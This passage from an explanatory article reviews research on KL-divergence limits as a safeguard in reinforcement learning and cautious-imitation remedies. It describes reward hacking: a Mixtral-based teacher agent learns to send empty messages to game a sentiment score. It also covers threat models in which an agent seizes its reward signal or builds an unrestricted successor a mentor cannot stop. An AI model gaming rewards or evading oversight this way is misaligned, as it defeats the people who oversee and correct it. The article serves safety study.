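5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-scoring plan gives it. The logarithm of the probability ratio can't exceed Δ ln 2.

If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the plan a probability of at least about one in a million, and the agent could follow it with certainty while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator to no more than 13.9 nats. This bound does not depend on how many steps the plan has.

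More demonstrations don't tighten the limit much. They make some events familiar, but simple new events never run out. Reaching step one trillion, for example, is a new event with a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent could imitate people until such an event, leaving its KL budget unused, and then stop imitating them.

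The theorem proves only that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit. It implies disaster only if near-maximal scores require something disastrous, such as seizing control of the reward signal, and if the agent can find such a plan. Cohen and colleagues think this is fairly plausible for advanced agents.

They also prove that limiting total variation distance would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the flawed score, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference, but this gives no protection if the reference is an imitator that assigns every action some probability.

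### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the reference. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

A constant KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy that outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never got started. The alternative was a network that has a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and controls how much of it to spend on each token.

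With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the classifier scored as neutral (0.5). Empty exchanges are short, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it established the silence only part of the time.

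GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it favoured the more optimized agent, with 95% margins of error.

| Comparison | Judged better (%) | Judged more complex or unpredictable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3 ± 4.1 | 29.0 ± 5.1 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 ± 4.3 | 14.3 ± 4.0 |

Both agents were worse than the reference, though a teacher that sends empty messages is not catastrophic. The experimenters also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL divergence available per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. This fits the proof, in which switching behaviour adds to the KL divergence once and continuing the new behaviour adds very little.

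The results come from three runs with 20 nats and three with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded a fourth 10-nat run, which they considered insufficiently optimized because its agent earned much less reward than the others. Excluding it is reasonable when studying what successful optimizers do, but it makes the comparison figures overstate how reliably trained agents find the exploit.

The experiment also left part of the theory untested. The proof relies on near-optimal plans having short descriptions. Silence was probably optimal here, but its simplicity doesn't come from its being optimal, so Cohen and colleagues don't count this step as verified. They also say that the base model and the training were too weak to validate the theorem directly. The agent's policy network was a single trainable layer on top of Mixtral, a model from 2023, so the absence of more elaborate strategies is only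 weak evidence about current agents.

The researchers also did not measure how far the agent was from real people. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who behaved like the agent, which would put the agent more than 10 nats from human behaviour. This seems likely, but it is a guess. A budget of 20 nats also lets an agent make any behaviour certain if its reference gives that behaviour a probability above one in 485 million, so the 20-nat agent might have learned silence even from a perfect model of human conversation.

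### Would a real reference leave so much room?

Nobody can build the imitator in the theorem, and a real model might give dangerous plans far less probability. The constant in Δ includes the length of a planning program, which could easily be 1,000 bits in a practical programming language. At that length, the theorem guarantees the plan a probability of only about one in $10^{301}$, and a policy that follows it with certainty could be up to 693 nats from the imitator.

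This objection is strong against the theorem's literal numbers, but it defends a KL limit less well than one might expect. The table shows the highest probability a policy could assign to a dangerous plan.

| Probability under the reference | Ratio cap of 100 | KL limit of 1 nat | KL limit of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10⁴ | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 4.3% | 74% |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10²⁸ | 1.6% | 30% |
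| 1 in 10³⁰¹ | 1 in 10²⁹⁹ | 0.15% | 2.9% |

If the reference gives a harmful behavior a tiny probability, a ratio cap protects against it much better than a KL limit does. If the KL limit applies to each step rather than to the whole task, a long enough task allows a total divergence of even 693 nats. These are worst cases, and training may never reach them unless the agent can plan how to get there.

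Some real references also spread probability over actions much less widely than the theorem's reference does. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate experts in simulated robot tasks by predicting a normal distribution over actions. The spread of this distribution shrank almost to zero in situations unlike the demonstrations, where uncertainty should have been greatest.

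A reference that is confident in situations the expert never faced gives unfamiliar actions very little probability, so the KL penalty keeps the agent close to the reference. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation and their means differ by 0.1, the KL divergence between them is 0.5 nats when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 50 nats when it is 0.01. But the reference is only guessing in those situations, and the guess may be bad. In experiments by Rudner and colleagues, this confidence made learning slow and unstable, and a reference whose uncertainty grew away from the demonstrations gave better results. The added uncertainty helps the agent learn, but it also lets the agent move further from the reference under the same KL limit in the situations the developer knows least about.

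Language models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple, repetitive behaviour was possible within 20 nats of Mixtral. This doesn't show whether a complicated harmful plan is possible within the same distance of a current model, which may depend on how easily a few words can steer the model into it. A plan that would take thousands of bits to program could take far fewer to start if the model has already learned it from its training data.

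### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the reference with a more cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person it imitates. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models with equal or greater weight. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it, and asks the person for help with the remaining probability.

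For example, suppose one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each. The imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20%. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it on its own.

Suppose the true model of the person is among those the imitator considers. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the person would. Lowering the reference probability can only raise the logarithm of the probability ratio, so

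$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator}) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{person})$$

A policy within 1 nat of the cautious imitator is therefore within 1 nat of the person. If the engineer never deletes the database, the policy can't either. A ratio cap carries over in the same way, which would help quantilizers because they also depend on their reference.

One drawback is that requests for help take the person's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking for help have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rarer. In a toy example, an imitator learned to make restaurant recommendations for three clients of a travel agency. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict this. If all the models in the example started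 with equal weight, the bound on the sum would be about $2\times10^{50}$, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps.

The guarantee also requires a set of models that includes the true one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. Choosing α requires a good guess at the true model's starting weight, and they offer no general guidance on how to make it. No one knows how to approximate the method well for large language models. An ensemble of ordinary models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

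Staying close to human behaviour also limits what an agent can achieve. Replying to Cohen and colleagues on LessWrong, one reader argued that the plan works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. Another reader answered that anyone who can extrapolate rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first reader disagreed, since people can recognize that curing malaria is good even if they would never have taken the steps towards it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may limit superhuman performance, but still expect it to allow "decently-superhuman" results.

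### Other ways to build in caution

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an open-minded predictor's uncertainty to trigger caution. The agent normally receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of −$L$ is possible. After a simple new event, it can't rule out that all future rewards will be −$L$. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With $L$ = 1,999, a 0.1% chance that all future rewards will be −$L$ is enough for the mentor to take over.

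Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is large enough for a given event, the agent's own optimizing policy will never be the first to cause it. But the required $L$ doubles with every extra bit in the event's description, and a larger $L$ makes the agent more conservative. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may hand over control when it is close to a useful discovery. Like the ideal imitator, the agent isn't computable. They add that it might build a successor without the same restriction, which a mentor could be unable to stop.

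A narrower assumption can replace the ideal predictor. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. They aim for an agent whose overall chance of avoiding an irreparable error approaches the mentor's. The assumption is least reliable when two situations look alike but differ in a way that affects safety.

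Developers can also build caution into the proxy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give lower scores where it might be wrong. A KL penalty greatly improved policies' performance with the ordinary reward model but reduced it with the pessimistic one.

Consensus sampling, the method of Kalai and colleagues, is easier to build than the cautious imitator because it needs only a set of existing models and the probabilities they assign to outputs. In each round, it draws a response from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. If it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds, it gives no answer. The risk of a harmful answer is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

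Suppose two of three models give a certain harmful response one time in a million, while the third has a hidden flaw and always gives it. Choosing a model at random would produce the harmful response about a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s$ = 2 and $R$ = 10 would produce it at most once in 100,000 attempts. The system would fail to answer about 0.1% of the time if the two sound models had identical distributions, but about 90% of the time if their distributions overlapped by 2%. Kalai and colleagues warn that the distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to identify models that are unsafe for a particular task and exclude them from the group.

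Using several reference models protects against a flaw in a minority of them, but not against one they share. If all three models learned from the same human data, each might assign a one-in-a-million probability to an action that no person in the data would take. Their agreement would then be no evidence that those people would take it.
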